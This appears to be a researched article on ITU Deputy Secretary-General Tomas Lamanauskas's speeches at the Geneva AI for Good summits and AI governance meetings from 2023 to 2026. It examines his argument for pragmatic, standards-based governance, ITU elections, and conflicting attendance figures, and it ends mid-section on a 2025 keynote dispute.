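# Tomas Lamanauskas at the AI for Good Global Summit and the ITU's AI Governance Day

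## Lamanauskas, the ITU and the Geneva meetings

Tomas Lamanauskas is a Lithuanian telecoms official and the Deputy Secretary-General of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies. He took office on 1 January 2023 for a four-year term. The ITU organises the AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva, an annual meeting about using AI for development in fields such as health, education, farming and disaster response. In 2024 it added a day on AI governance, meaning the laws, standards and institutions that steer how people build and use AI. Lamanauskas closed the governance day that year, and he opened and closed its successor in 2025.

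States founded the ITU in 1865 to coordinate telegraph signals, and it became part of the UN system in 1949, according to Alexander (2026), in *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*. Most of its work still consists of coordinating who uses which radio frequencies and satellite orbits, and setting the specifications that let one country's networks connect to another's. Its members are 194 states and more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations, but only the states vote in its elections.

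Governments have disagreed for years over who should run this infrastructure. According to Alexander, the United States and its allies wanted companies and civil society to keep running the internet jointly with governments (the "multistakeholder" model), while Russia and China wanted governments in charge, and the ITU was one of the places where they fought over this. She thinks the American side has mostly won. She is hardly neutral, since she managed the US government's handover of its oversight of ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names and addresses. The AI meetings in Geneva follow the multistakeholder model, with company staff and academics attending alongside ministers.

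### What the ITU can and cannot do about AI

The ITU's oldest tool is the technical standard, an agreed specification for how a technology should work or how to test it. Shortly before the 2024 summit, the ITU's *Moving AI governance from principles to practice* counted over 220 AI-related ITU standards, while Lamanauskas said around 200 in a speech that June. Both figures include drafts as well as finished standards, so they don't show how many a company could apply today. Much of this work is specific to one sector, and the ITU does it with the relevant UN agency, such as the World Health Organization for medical AI or the Food and Agriculture Organization for farming.

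The ITU also trains people and advises governments. Lamanauskas described the training in the same speech, which he gave to a European conference on internet governance and which is transcribed by machine in EuroDIG Wiki's *Tomas Lamanauskas* (2024). The ITU runs competitions in which teams build and deploy machine-learning models matched to its standards, and it provides free computing power to teams that have none. More than 8,000 people had taken part by the time of the speech. Many governments could use the advice, since an ITU survey he cited found that 85% of countries had no regulatory framework for AI and that more than half of the respondents had no AI strategy.

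The ITU also convenes meetings, including those in Geneva. The AI for Good summit is the main annual event of a programme of the same name, which also includes hundreds of webinars and an online community.

None of this amounts to regulating AI companies. For radio, the ITU has a treaty and a 12-member Radio Regulations Board that interprets it and handles complaints about harmful interference. The ITU lists no comparable power over AI among its functions, and none to license developers, inspect models or impose fines. Its standards are normally voluntary and bind a company only where a national law or a contract makes them compulsory.

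At the ITU's press roundtable before the 2024 summit, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that the world badly lacks enforceable ways to stop people from building unsafe AI. He wanted standards to demand mathematical proof that a system would not cross certain "red lines", such as copying itself without permission or hacking into critical infrastructure. The ITU could in principle write such a standard, but some government would still have to enforce it. Robert Trager of the Centre for the Governance of AI pointed out that national enforcement also needs coordination, because a developer can do part of a model's training in one country and the next part in another. The ITU, with 194 member states, might help with this, at least by getting regulators to talk to each other.

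### The office and the man

Most UN agencies have one elected head, but the ITU has five elected officials: the Secretary-General, the Deputy Secretary-General, and the directors of its bureaux for radio, standards and development. Member states elect them by secret ballot at the Plenipotentiary Conference, the agency's highest governing body, which meets every four years. Each state has one vote, provided it is not behind on its payments. A candidate needs more than half the votes to win. If nobody has a majority after three ballots, the top two candidates go to a fourth. Nobody may serve more than two four-year terms in the same post.

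Member states elect the ITU's Deputy Secretary-General, so the Secretary-General does not pick her deputy. At the conference in Bucharest on 29 September 2022, they elected Doreen Bogdan-Martin of the United States as Secretary-General and then, in a separate vote later that day, Lamanauskas as deputy. He won in a single round (ITU, 2022). He received 105 of 176 votes, against candidates from South Korea and Samoa, according to the Lithuanian communications regulator's *Congratulations to Tomas Lamanauskas on winning the election for ITU Deputy Secretary-General* (RRT, 2022).

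Lamanauskas came from telecoms regulation and corporate policy. The World Meteorological Organization's biography, *Tomas Lamanauskas*, lists senior posts at national communications regulators in Europe, the Middle East and the Caribbean, as well as jobs as the ITU's head of corporate strategy and as public policy director at VEON, a group of mobile operators. This experience prepared him well to bring regulators and companies together, though none of those jobs was in AI.

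AI is not the main part of Lamanauskas's current job as the ITU's Deputy Secretary-General. According to the ITU's *Biography*, the deputy helps the Secretary-General manage the organisation, looks after its public and private members, and pursues its strategic goals. A more recent profile, Techritory's *Tomas Lamanauskas*, says he focuses on the agency's finances and operations and leads its work on investment in digital infrastructure. It lists emerging technologies further down, as an area to which he "contributes". Another elected official, Seizo Onoe, directs the standardization bureau and is responsible for the ITU's standards work, including its work on AI.

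Bogdan-Martin was the host and the public face. In 2024 she led the press roundtable, gave the welcome address on the governance day, and drew the conclusions from its morning discussions. The ITU's *AI Governance Day* includes only one remark by Lamanauskas in its account of the day, near the end, where he urges pragmatism rather than waiting for treaties. It also shows him speaking at a session beside Gabriela Ramos of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. His larger role was in running the governance day itself, especially in 2025. When the UN opened its own governance meeting in July 2026, Bogdan-Martin was again the ITU official quoted in the press release.

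### The inter-agency working group

Ramos shared the session with Lamanauskas because they co-chaired the UN's inter-agency working group on AI, through which UN agencies coordinate their work on the subject. She was then UNESCO's assistant director-general for social and human sciences.

Lamanauskas said in June 2024 that the group had been bringing the UN system together since 2020, while the ITU says it has co-led the group with UNESCO since 2021. Both dates can be right if the group began work a year before the two agencies shared the lead. Either way, the group is older than his time as deputy, since he was working in the private sector in September 2022. He was co-chair by June 2024 and most likely took on the role as part of his job as deputy, at some point after January 2023.

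The group is an internal body of UN staff that produces papers and guidelines. In its main 2024 product, a UN-wide paper on AI governance, the group identified more than 50 existing instruments. About half deal directly with AI, and the rest cover related areas such as data and cybersecurity. They include UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the World Health Organization's guidance on AI in health. The group offered this work to the governments then negotiating the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital policy due that September. The High-Level Advisory Body on AI is a separate panel of outside experts that the UN Secretary-General had set up to recommend how the world might govern AI.

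As co-chair, Lamanauskas could speak at the Geneva meetings for the UN agencies' joint work as well as for the ITU, and in the June 2024 speech he said outright that he was doing both. The role gave him no authority over the other agencies, which have their own heads and member states.

### The meetings and their names

The ITU has held the summit since 2017. Lamanauskas's first as deputy was in July 2023, and the sequence since then runs as follows.

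| Date | Meeting | Who convened it |
|---|---|---|
| 6–7 July 2023 | AI for Good Global Summit | ITU, with the Swiss government and other UN agencies |
| 29 May 2024 | AI Governance Day | ITU |
| 30–31 May 2024 | AI for Good Global Summit | ITU and the Swiss government, with 40 UN agencies |
| 8–11 July 2025 | AI for Good Global Summit | ITU, with the Swiss government and other UN agencies |
| 10 July 2025 | AI Governance Dialogue | ITU, during the summit |
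| 6–7 July 2026 | UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | UN, under a General Assembly mandate |
| 7–10 July 2026 | AI for Good Global Summit | ITU and the Swiss government, with more than 50 UN partners |

The AI Governance Day of 2024 was renamed the AI Governance Dialogue in 2025. The ITU organised both on its own initiative, in connection with its summit. The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a separate event, although it has nearly the same name as the ITU's 2025 event and also took place in Geneva in July.

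The ITU itself was inconsistent about whether the 2024 governance day was part of the summit. In its advance press release, the ITU (2024) first wrote that the summit would open with the governance day on 29 May, then that the summit would follow it on 30 and 31 May. Lamanauskas called the day part of the summit. So figures for the 2024 summit may or may not include the governance day. In the first half of the day, participants held high-level talks on putting regulatory frameworks into practice and compared cases from their own countries. The afternoon was open to the public, with sessions on AI safety, open-source models and standards.

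The General Assembly created the UN Global Dialogue by resolution, so every government has a seat by right, whereas in 2024 and 2025 governments came as the ITU's guests. The Dialogue's co-chairs were two ambassadors to the UN, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia. The ITU, which had hosted the earlier talks in Geneva, now helped staff the Dialogue. According to the ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), it formed the joint secretariat with UNESCO, the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and the Executive Office of the Secretary-General. The ITU and UNESCO, which also led the working group, coordinated the secretariat for the first session.

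The ITU's summit began on 7 July, the last day of the General Assembly's meeting. It is unclear whether the ITU also held its own governance day in 2026. Digital Watch's *AI for Good Global Summit 2026 puts Geneva at centre* (2026), a preview of the week, mentions discussions of standards, safety and misinformation alongside the demonstrations and exhibits, but no separate governance day. A preview is weak evidence of what took place. The ITU may have dropped its own day because the General Assembly's meeting was nearby, but that is a guess.

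### The 2026 election

Lamanauskas is about to leave. The Plenipotentiary Conference met again in Doha in November 2026, and he was eligible for a second term as deputy but did not run. The ITU's *Elections* lists three candidates for the post: Carlos Baigorri of Brazil, Stephen Bereaux of the Bahamas and Adel Darwish of Bahrain. Lamanauskas is not listed for that or any other elected office. An earlier version of the list, which included Bosun Tijani of Nigeria but not yet Darwish, did not name him either, and neither version gives reasons.

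On 13 November member states elected Darwish with 90 of 177 votes, one more than a bare majority. TeleSemana (2026), a Latin American telecoms news site, reconstructed the earlier rounds from Brazilian reporting. Baigorri led Darwish by 56 votes to 54 until some of Baigorri's supporters switched to the candidate from the Bahamas. Baigorri then fell to third with 51 votes and was eliminated, while Darwish again received 54 and gained 36 more in the last round. Darwish has directed the ITU's regional office for the Arab states since 2020.

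Bogdan-Martin will stay in her post after running unopposed and winning 164 of 173 votes the day before, according to Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed*. Onoe will continue to lead the standards bureau, with a new term from January 2027 to December 2030, according to the Japanese news report *ITU電気通信標準化局長に尾上誠蔵氏が再選 2030年末まで2期目* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The ITU had already given 1 January 2027 as the start date for the whole new leadership team. Lamanauskas's four-year term ends the day before, on 31 December 2026.

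## What Lamanauskas said at the meetings

Lamanauskas spoke at the Geneva meetings every year from 2023 to 2026. He gave his most detailed speech at the close of the first AI Governance Day, on 29 May 2024. He argued that governments should not wait for treaties on AI, because UN agencies already have rules and standards that countries can use. On the other occasions he mostly welcomed people, introduced speakers and thanked them.

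### How reliable the transcripts are

Lamanauskas's exact words for 2024 and 2025 come from machine transcripts on the news site Digital Watch, which says it cannot guarantee their accuracy. The transcripts do contain errors. In *From principles to implementation* (2024), he talks about "the UAI" and a new "UAI office". He must have meant the EU's AI Act and the European Commission's AI Office, since he adds that a friend at the Commission had texted him that day about setting it up. One of the office's units appears as "AI for Social Girls". The last word must have been "Good", since he jokes that the ITU may have to claim copyright on the name.

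The site's machine-written summaries are worse, because they present misheard words as fact. In the 2024 summary, the Commission establishes "a UAI office", and the analysis of his 2025 opening remarks misdates that year's event to 2024.

His main argument does not depend on any doubtful word in the machine transcript. The ITU's own report on the 2024 governance day also says that Lamanauskas and Ramos called for governance to keep pace with technology. Where the transcript has him praising the UN's "renditions and innovation", the ITU report corrects "renditions" to "traditions". The 2023 quotations come from the ITU's own writers, who may have tidied them.

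### 2023: guardrails and the people offline

On 30 May 2023, before his first summit as deputy, Lamanauskas told an ITU advisory group that technical standards had never received so much attention, and noted that G7 leaders had just called for standards to keep AI "trustworthy". In *Standards for trustworthy technologies and a green, inclusive future for all*, an article he based on those remarks, he asked standards writers to consider climate, gender and human rights as well as technical matters.

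At the summit that July, he said that AI, like any technology, needs guardrails "so that the good prevails over the risky", according to ITU News' *Flagship United Nations AI event kicked off in Geneva at historic moment*. ITU News' *Working together for a better AI future* has the same phrase in a different sentence, about using AI to rescue the UN's development goals, so he may have used it twice.

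In an interview at the summit, reported by Bustos Iliescu in *2.7 billion people are still not even online*, Lamanauskas worried that people were losing sight of the good that AI can do. As evidence, he cited more than 280 AI projects across the UN system, 85% of which related directly to the development goals. These figures don't measure whether the projects worked.

Lamanauskas was cautious about ethics, which he called complicated and "still a very evolving question". He listed the usual principles, such as transparency, accountability and fairness, and emphasized inclusiveness most. The 2.7 billion people who were still offline could not use AI, and Bustos Iliescu adds that they lacked the means to protect themselves from its risks. A bank or a ministry can use AI to make decisions about someone who is offline.

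The historian Yuval Noah Harari told the summit that AI was both the most dangerous technology ever created and potentially the most beneficial, and that the world needed new regulatory bodies as soon as possible, according to ITU News. Other participants proposed a registry of AI applications and a global observatory. Existing agencies can probably handle much of AI, each in its own field, if it resembles earlier technologies, but not if Harari is right that it is more dangerous. A year later, Lamanauskas argued for starting with the existing agencies.

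### 2024: the case for pragmatic governance

Lamanauskas began his 2024 closing speech by listing recent government action on AI, including the EU's AI Act, the US executive order on AI, China's regulations and the G7's Hiroshima process. He then turned to the UN's work and recalled that the summit had started seven years earlier as a "solution summit", where people discussed how to use AI. He said people had since become more afraid of AI, so the summit now dealt with safeguards as well.

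His argument, put in order, has four steps:

1. Treaties take too long to negotiate, and sometimes even ordinary laws do. If governments wait for them, he said, "technology will always overtake us".
2. UN agencies already have norms that governments can apply to AI.
3. Governments should therefore combine general frameworks, such as UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, with rules for each sector. Experts in health, farming, transport and disaster management know best how AI will work in their own fields.
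4. Technical standards should supply the detail. He said the ITU was putting them at the core of its work on AI governance.

In 2025 he added a reason for the fourth step, saying that international standards help keep policy and regulation flexible. For instance, a law might require a medical AI system to be accurate but leave the method of measuring accuracy to a standard. Engineers can then update the method without parliament having to amend the law.

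The second step is based on a paper that his inter-agency working group had just finished, later issued as the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *United Nations system white paper on artificial intelligence governance* (2024). The board brings together the heads of UN bodies, and two of its committees had asked for the paper in October 2023. The working group surveyed 45 UN entities and interviewed experts from ten of them to compile the list of more than 50 instruments, ranging from treaties to technical standards.

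Some old instruments fit AI quite well. In 2019 the UN's Committee on the Rights of the Child adopted guidelines on child sexual abuse material. They do not mention AI, but they encourage states to outlaw "representations of non-existing children", which covers AI-generated images.

The number 50 is weaker evidence than it sounds, though, because the agencies named their own instruments and the working group said it had not assessed their quality. Several of the strongest are binding treaties, including the main human rights covenants, and the UN can offer these norms because states once waited for a treaty. Even those treaties bind states rather than AI companies. The working group also recommended a "pragmatic approach" and complained about the slow pace of international law, much as Lamanauskas did, but he co-chaired the group, so its agreement is not independent support for his view.

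### The survey figure

To show how much work was left, Lamanauskas cited an ITU survey. He said that fewer than half of the 193 countries that received it had an AI strategy. ITU sent the survey to member states on 21 September 2023 with a letter titled *Artificial Intelligence Landscape Survey* (2023).

The ITU published one figure from the survey, that 85% had no AI regulations. In her foreword to the ITU's report on the governance day, Bogdan-Martin specified that this meant 85% of the states that responded. This figure and the one on AI strategies can both be right, because a country can have a strategy without having any regulations.

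The figure of 193 is misleading. The ITU did not learn from the survey whether a country that never replied had a strategy, but a listener would naturally have counted it among those without one. In his June speech, about two weeks later, Lamanauskas was more careful and spoke only of respondents. ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit 2024* (2024) also gives the 85% as a share of all member states, whereas Bogdan-Martin, in a magazine article, correctly limited the other 15% to governments that had replied. None of these statements includes the number of replies, so there is no way to work out a figure for all 193.

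His broader point probably holds anyway, at least for poorer countries. At the UN Global Dialogue in July 2026, Paula Bogantes Zamora of Costa Rica cited a preliminary scientific assessment that fewer than a third of developing countries had national AI strategies, according to the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*. The ITU has asked member states again, in its *Artificial Intelligence Landscape Survey 2025* (2025), with replies due by 10 January 2026, in time for that year's summit.

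### Are standards faster, and who enforces them?

Unlike treaties, standards need no ratification, and the people who wrote them can revise them when the technology changes. With help from the AI for Good programme, the ITU has also set up open groups to draft specifications faster than its formal process allows. But in the paper from the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination, the working group conceded that introducing, testing and adopting an international standard can take several years. That is about as long as the EU took to pass its AI Act.

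A lack of technical tools may be a bigger obstacle than slow lawmaking. In *Key findings on the state of global AI Governance* (2024), Reinhard Scholl, programme chair of the ITU's 2024 summit, described a gap between regulation and the tools available for monitoring and controlling AI systems. If nobody knows how to test a model for some dangerous behaviour, a standards body can't specify the test any sooner than a parliament can.

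Joining standards to laws is also harder than Lamanauskas made it sound. Syed Ahmed of Infosys, an IT company that has to comply with many countries' rules at once, gave an example in the session of the 2026 Dialogue that the United Nations transcribed. He said that the transparency requirement in one international standard is that a company can explain its model, while the requirement in the EU's AI Act is that it can produce evidence such as system logs. When Infosys tried to build an AI tool to match up the different requirements, it found that it could compare them only by going several levels down, to the individual controls.

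The bigger gap is enforcement, because ITU standards are normally voluntary. The working group hoped that government purchasing and market pressure would help, but doubted that the market would do much for standards on fundamental research, which is far from becoming a product. Much of an AI lab's work before it releases a product seems to be research of this kind.

Aviation shows how voluntary and binding rules can work together. The UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO, audits states but cannot enforce its standards. The standards work largely because governments back them with law. Many countries have written them into national law, and US authorities can bar flights that don't meet them from American airspace. The working group that used this example warned against copying it too directly. States spent decades agreeing on what makes an aeroplane safe, and they have no such agreement on AI.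 AI is also easier to spread, and anyone can download some AI models.

In the paper, the working group also argued for tackling one specific issue at a time, using as its example the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals damaging the ozone layer. Every country has ratified it and the ozone layer is recovering, so the example is awkward for anyone who wants to play down treaties.

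Lamanauskas did not address enforcement in any of his recorded remarks at the meetings. Bogdan-Martin did call for "actionable, enforceable technical standards" in the ITU's report, but she did not say who would enforce them. Lamanauskas said that the world needs global governance and should not wait for treaties before acting, but he never said that standards should replace them. Read that way, his argument is sound but fairly modest. Standards would help a health ministry that wants to buy diagnostic software and has no AI law to guide it, but they would do little to restrain a developer that prefers to ignore them.

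### 2025: from five themes to four

At the end of the 2024 governance day, Lamanauskas summed up what he had heard in five themes. He opened the 2025 event by recalling four, according to Digital Watch's *Opening address of the co-chairs of the AI Governance Dialogue* (2025).

| Theme | In the 2024 closing speech | In the 2025 opening remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible frameworks | Tie AI closely to ethics and human rights | Develop the frameworks together |
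| Interoperability | Between technology platforms, so that smaller providers can take part, and between regulatory approaches | Between technical platforms and between regulatory approaches |
| International technical standards | Keep AI working for the good of humanity | Keep policy and regulation flexible and agile |
| Digital divides | Use AI to bridge them, and avoid creating new ones | Not on the list |
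| Solidarity and resource sharing | Share computing power and other resources | On the list, without examples |

The later list omits the digital divide and the tie to ethics and human rights. It still includes standards, but with a different purpose. Lamanauskas gave no reason for the changes, and there may not be one, since he was summarizing a whole day's discussion in a few sentences before introducing the co-chairs.

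Lamanauskas raised both missing subjects again that evening. In Digital Watch's *Closing remarks* (2025), he says that human values must be at the core of AI governance. He also describes a "huge hunger" for inclusive governance, meaning that people wanted access, skills, infrastructure and a seat at the table. This describes the digital divide, so its absence from the shorter list is poor evidence that the ITU had lost interest in it.

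He also said that evening that "the real work begins now" and that participants had to move from dialogue to action, so that the principles they had discussed would shape both the AI systems already in use and future ones. He did not name an action, a deadline or anyone responsible. The ITU had left the substantive conclusions to the two co-chairs, and they were more specific. Anne Bouverot, France's special envoy for AI, said that principles would remain "hollow" without practical tools and technical standards. Majed Sultan Al Mesmar, who heads the UAE's telecoms and digital government regulator, asked for benchmarks and audit protocols.

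### 2026: the UN AI Resource Hub

Lamanauskas spoke at the UN Global Dialogue on 7 July 2026, but no transcript of him at that week's AI for Good summit has been found. The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, another machine transcript, records his remarks but misspells his name. He was there to present the UN AI Resource Hub, an online catalogue of the UN's AI projects. The General Assembly's 20-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society had asked the inter-agency working group to map the UN's AI training and fellowships, look for gaps and report to the Dialogue. The new version of the hub was a first step, and he recommended it to governments as a "one-stop shop".

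He made no argument about governance this time, but the hub follows from his 2024 call for countries to use what the UN already had. He said the hub contained more than 1,000 initiatives from 55 UN entities, which gives some idea of how scattered the UN's work is. UNESCO's Maria Gabriel, who spoke next, counted 623 initiatives across 66 entities and said only 87 of the initiatives involved more than one entity. Neither speaker explained the difference between the totals. They may have been counting different things, or the automatic transcription may have got a number wrong.

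### Severe risks from frontier AI

Lamanauskas said very little at these meetings about frontier AI (the most capable models) or the worst harm it might do. In 2023 he spoke about risk in general terms. In 2024 he mentioned that year's AI safety summit in Seoul, but the only specific harms he discussed were deepfakes, misinformation and new digital divides. He did not mention people losing control of AI systems or using them to build weapons.

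The subject was on the programme in 2025. In the opening session that Digital Watch transcribed, Al Mesmar promised "deep dives into frontier risks and safety", while Lamanauskas's preview of the day mentioned technical policy, skills and infrastructure. That evening Al Mesmar said that as models grow more capable, it becomes more important to govern computing power and large foundation models, the general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. He wanted thorough risk assessment and clear accountability for them. Lamanauskas spoke after him and did not address these points.

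His 2024 argument also fits these risks badly, because it relies on experts in each sector for much of the work, and a general-purpose model belongs to no single sector. His working group saw part of the problem, writing in the paper from the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination that certifying such models would take several agencies working together, and that the UN's role in existential risks needed "further deliberations". A voluntary standard also won't stop a developer that is willing to cross the red lines Stuart Russell described before the 2024 summit.

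In June 2026 the UN's scientific panel on AI warned that the technology could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users", according to UN Geneva's *AI Governance* (2026). Lamanauskas did not mention the warning when he spoke at the Dialogue the following month. He had a few minutes to present a catalogue of training courses and projects, so the omission is weak evidence of what he thinks of the danger.

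## Who attended, and what the attendance figures show

About 200 senior people attended round tables at each of the ITU's governance days in 2024 and 2025, including ministers, regulators, UN officials, company staff and academics. Lamanauskas put the 2025 figure at over 9,000, but that probably counts everyone in the convention centre, including people who came to see the robots.

### Round tables and public sessions

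On the morning of the first AI Governance Day, 200 people sat at 20 tables of ten, according to the ITU's report on the event. Each table had ministers or regulators, UN officials, people from companies, universities and civil society, an expert adviser and a note-taker. ITU staff assigned the seats and tried to balance regions and genders. Each table discussed one of three themes: which rules for AI exist, how to put them into practice, and how to ensure inclusion and trust.

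The ITU's programme page, *Maximizing benefits, minimizing risks and bridging the AI tooling gap*, is marked "Invitation Only", but the ITU also admitted people who bought a "Leaders Pass". The talks followed the Chatham House Rule, so participants could repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The ITU streamed the public afternoon panels online.

In 2025 the round tables took place over lunch, between public sessions. The organisers limited the lunch to 200 people at 20 tables, according to Vatican City State's *The President of the Governorate at the AI Governance Day*. The guests heard short speeches, including one by Alar Karis, the president of Estonia, and then held an open discussion.

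### The participants

Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and works with the Centre for the Governance of AI, moderated all of the 2024 Governance Day. Ministers from Guinea, Namibia, Colombia and Bangladesh spoke. The United States, China, Japan, South Korea and the European Commission sent senior officials to describe their approaches. The heads of the UN's labour, food and intellectual property agencies sat on a panel with Bogdan-Martin.

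Three leading AI companies had speakers that day. OpenAI sent Lane Dilg, its head of strategic partnerships, Meta sent its director of privacy policy, and Google sent its head of international organizations. Judging by their titles, all three worked on policy or outside relations rather than building or testing models. Dilg joined Stuart Russell, Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, and Hakim Hacid of the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi on the safety panel, which was scheduled for half an hour. The Google and Meta speakers were on a longer panel about open and proprietary models, with speakers from the Linux Foundation, the Wikimedia Foundation and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk.

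ITU's *AI Governance Dialogue Roundtable Lunch* lists about 160 guests for the 2025 lunch, including the day's two co-chairs, Anne Bouverot of France and Majed Sultan Al Mesmar of the UAE. Roughly two-thirds of the government officials on the list came from developing countries. China and Russia sent deputy ministers, and the United States sent the acting head of its cyberspace and digital policy bureau.

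The companies on the list include OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Huawei, ZTE and China Mobile, but not Anthropic, Google or Meta. AI safety was well represented, with researchers such as Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville and Jaime Fernández Fisac of Princeton, staff of government safety institutes in Japan, Canada and France, and small organisations such as SaferAI and Concordia AI. Almost all of these specialists worked in rich countries or China, while the officials at the lunch came from a wider range of countries.

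Some of the same people discussed frontier AI on a public panel at the summit. In *Governing advanced AI in practice*, Acosta lists speakers from Concordia AI, the European Commission, Tsinghua University, the messaging service Signal and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. An Amazon Web Services executive moderated. Brian Tse of Concordia AI warned about misuse, accidents, loss of control and disruption to jobs. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum wanted formal standards for managing such risks, in much less time than standards bodies usually need. So the summit covered the severe risks that Lamanauskas left out of his speeches.

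### The 2024 figures

In his closing speech, transcribed by Digital Watch, Lamanauskas said that 45 ministers or their representatives, 25 regulators, 25 UN representatives and over 100 people from industry and academia had attended that morning. These figures add up to at least 195, which is consistent with the 200 in the ITU's report. He added that there were 1,500 people in the halls of the conference centre.

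He also said that more than half of the morning's participants came from developing countries. Before the event, IT-Online (2024) reported that ministers and regulators from over 70 governments would attend, nearly half of them representing developing countries. Both statements can be true, because the first is about people and the second is about governments, and plans may also have changed. Lamanauskas's figures add up to 70 ministers and regulators, but a country can send both, so they probably represented fewer than 70 governments.

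### Reconciling the 2025 figures

Attendance figures for 2025 range from 200 to 11,000. The largest, from the ITU's closing press release (2025), covers both the summit and the WSIS+20 High-Level Event, a UN meeting on digital development in the same convention centre, Palexpo. Lamanauskas and Bouverot gave other figures in their speeches.

| Figure for 2025 | Who gave it | What it probably counts |
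|---|---|---|
| Over 11,000, from 169 countries | ITU | Everyone who attended either event during the week |
| Over 9,000 | Lamanauskas | People registered or expected at Palexpo that day |
| More than 350 | Bouverot | People at the governance sessions |
| 220 | Lamanauskas | People expected at the lunch |
| 200 | Vatican City State | Places at the lunch tables |

Lamanauskas gave the figure of 9,000 at about 9:30 a.m., according to Digital Watch, so it more likely came from registrations than from a count at the door. He said these people were "in Palexpo today", which would include the exhibition and perhaps the neighbouring WSIS event. The figure of 220 was also a forecast, since lunch had not begun. It may include speakers and staff on top of the 200 places. The ITU's list has about 160 names, perhaps because it is incomplete or because some guests did not come.

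Bouverot's figure is the hardest to explain. In the Digital Watch transcript, she speaks of "more than 350 participants from over 170 countries" at the summit, or about two people per country. But the ITU counted only 169 countries among all 11,000 participants that week. She probably combined the number of people at the governance sessions with the number of countries represented over the whole week. The automatic transcription may also have got a number wrong.

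Lamanauskas supported his claim that the platform was the most inclusive with a figure of 76% from developing countries, which is also ambiguous. If it refers to people, nearly 7,000 of the 9,000 came from developing countries, which would be remarkable for a conference in Switzerland. It may instead refer to the countries represented, since roughly three-quarters of the world's countries are developing by common definitions. That would still be a good record for a meeting on AI governance, but it would be weak evidence of where most attendees came from.

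### Did attendance really grow sixfold?

Lamanauskas compared the 9,000 with the 1,500 of the year before and called the voices in the room "exponentially more numerous". The two figures are not directly comparable. In 2024 the governance day took place before the main summit, in a smaller conference centre. In 2025 it fell on the third day of the summit, which had a 20,000-square-metre exhibition with over 100 live demonstrations, as the ITU (2025) announced beforehand. The 9,000 therefore probably includes people who came to Palexpo that day for the exhibition and attended no governance sessions.

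Narrower counts show less growth. The round tables had about 200 places in both years. The number of ministers and regulators rose from 70 to over 100. That is an increase of more than 40% if Lamanauskas counted them the same way both times, but he didn't say whether the second figure also includes ministers' representatives. His figures for the UN went from 25 representatives to over 40 delegations, and a delegation can have several members. His figures for industry and academia, over 100 and then more than 2,300, can't be compared because the first covers a morning of round tables and the second covers everyone in Palexpo.

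In-person attendance at the summit as a whole grew from 2,500 in 2023 to 5,000 in 2024 and 11,000 in 2025, according to an ITU presentation to its Council. But the 2025 figure matches the press release's total for both events, so attendance for AI for Good alone was probably lower.

### The 2026 figures

In 2026, over 12,000 people from 177 countries came to Geneva for the week, which included the summit, the WSIS Forum and the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026). *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), puts the Dialogue at over 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries. In *Together for AI for Good*, a speech given the day after the Dialogue closed, Bogdan-Martin (2026) spoke of leaders from more than 160 countries. Leaders are a narrower group than participants,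 so both country counts can be right.

The only attendance figure for the summit itself is an estimate of about 4,000 by an attendee, Richardson (2026), in *AI for Good Summit in Geneva, Switzerland*. She doesn't explain how she arrived at it, and the size of a four-day event is hard to judge from inside the halls. Adding her estimate to the Dialogue's 4,200 would count many people twice, since the two meetings were back to back in the same building.

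The best comparison is between the weekly totals, which rose by about 9%, from 11,000 to 12,000. Even this may overstate the growth of the ITU's own events, because the 2026 total probably includes people who came only for the UN Dialogue. The price of passes to the 2026 summit may also have kept some people away. Entry was free for government delegations, UN staff and under-18s. ITU member companies got a 25% discount, and non-governmental organisations accredited to the UN in Geneva could get two passes each.

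### Who shaped the conclusions

Most of the people in these counts had little say in what the meetings concluded. At a table of ten in 2024, a participant might speak for a few minutes and write a comment on a card. The ITU received about 150 cards and used them in its report. But the report also included text written before the discussion, taken from briefing notes that the ITU had prepared with the help of independent experts and sent out about two weeks earlier.

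Trager's group at Oxford had the most visible influence among the outsiders. It worked with the ITU to develop the day's proceedings, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Importance of AI international reporting regimes highlighted at key summits*. In the report's acknowledgments, the ITU thanked Trager for guidance on planning and access to his network of experts. Two of his Oxford colleagues compiled the report's lists of national and international AI initiatives. Two researchers at RAND, an American think tank, advised on compute governance, or control over the computing power that AI needs.

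The report covers compute governance in some depth. Two of the papers the ITU lists as sources are on that subject, and Trager and Lennart Heim, one of the RAND researchers, co-wrote both. There is nothing improper in this, since someone had to draft the report and these people know the field. But the space given to the topic doesn't show that 200 leaders thought it especially important, and because of the Chatham House Rule, outsiders can't check who raised it at the tables.

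In 2025 the co-chairs led the lunch and presented the conclusions. Bouverot missed the opening and arrived late for the closing session, where she spoke. By her own account, she had also spoken earlier in the day. Lamanauskas told the audience that morning that Bouverot's staff were probably taking "copious notes" for her report, so they may have drafted much of it.

### The dispute over a 2025 keynote

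On 8 July 2025, two days before the governance dialogue, the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane gave a keynote at the summit criticising the idea of "AI for social good". She leads the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin. About two hours before the talk, organisers told her to change it substantially or withdraw, according to Birhane (2025), in *AI for Good [Appearance?]*. She says she had sent them an abstract more than a month earlier and her slides a week earlier.

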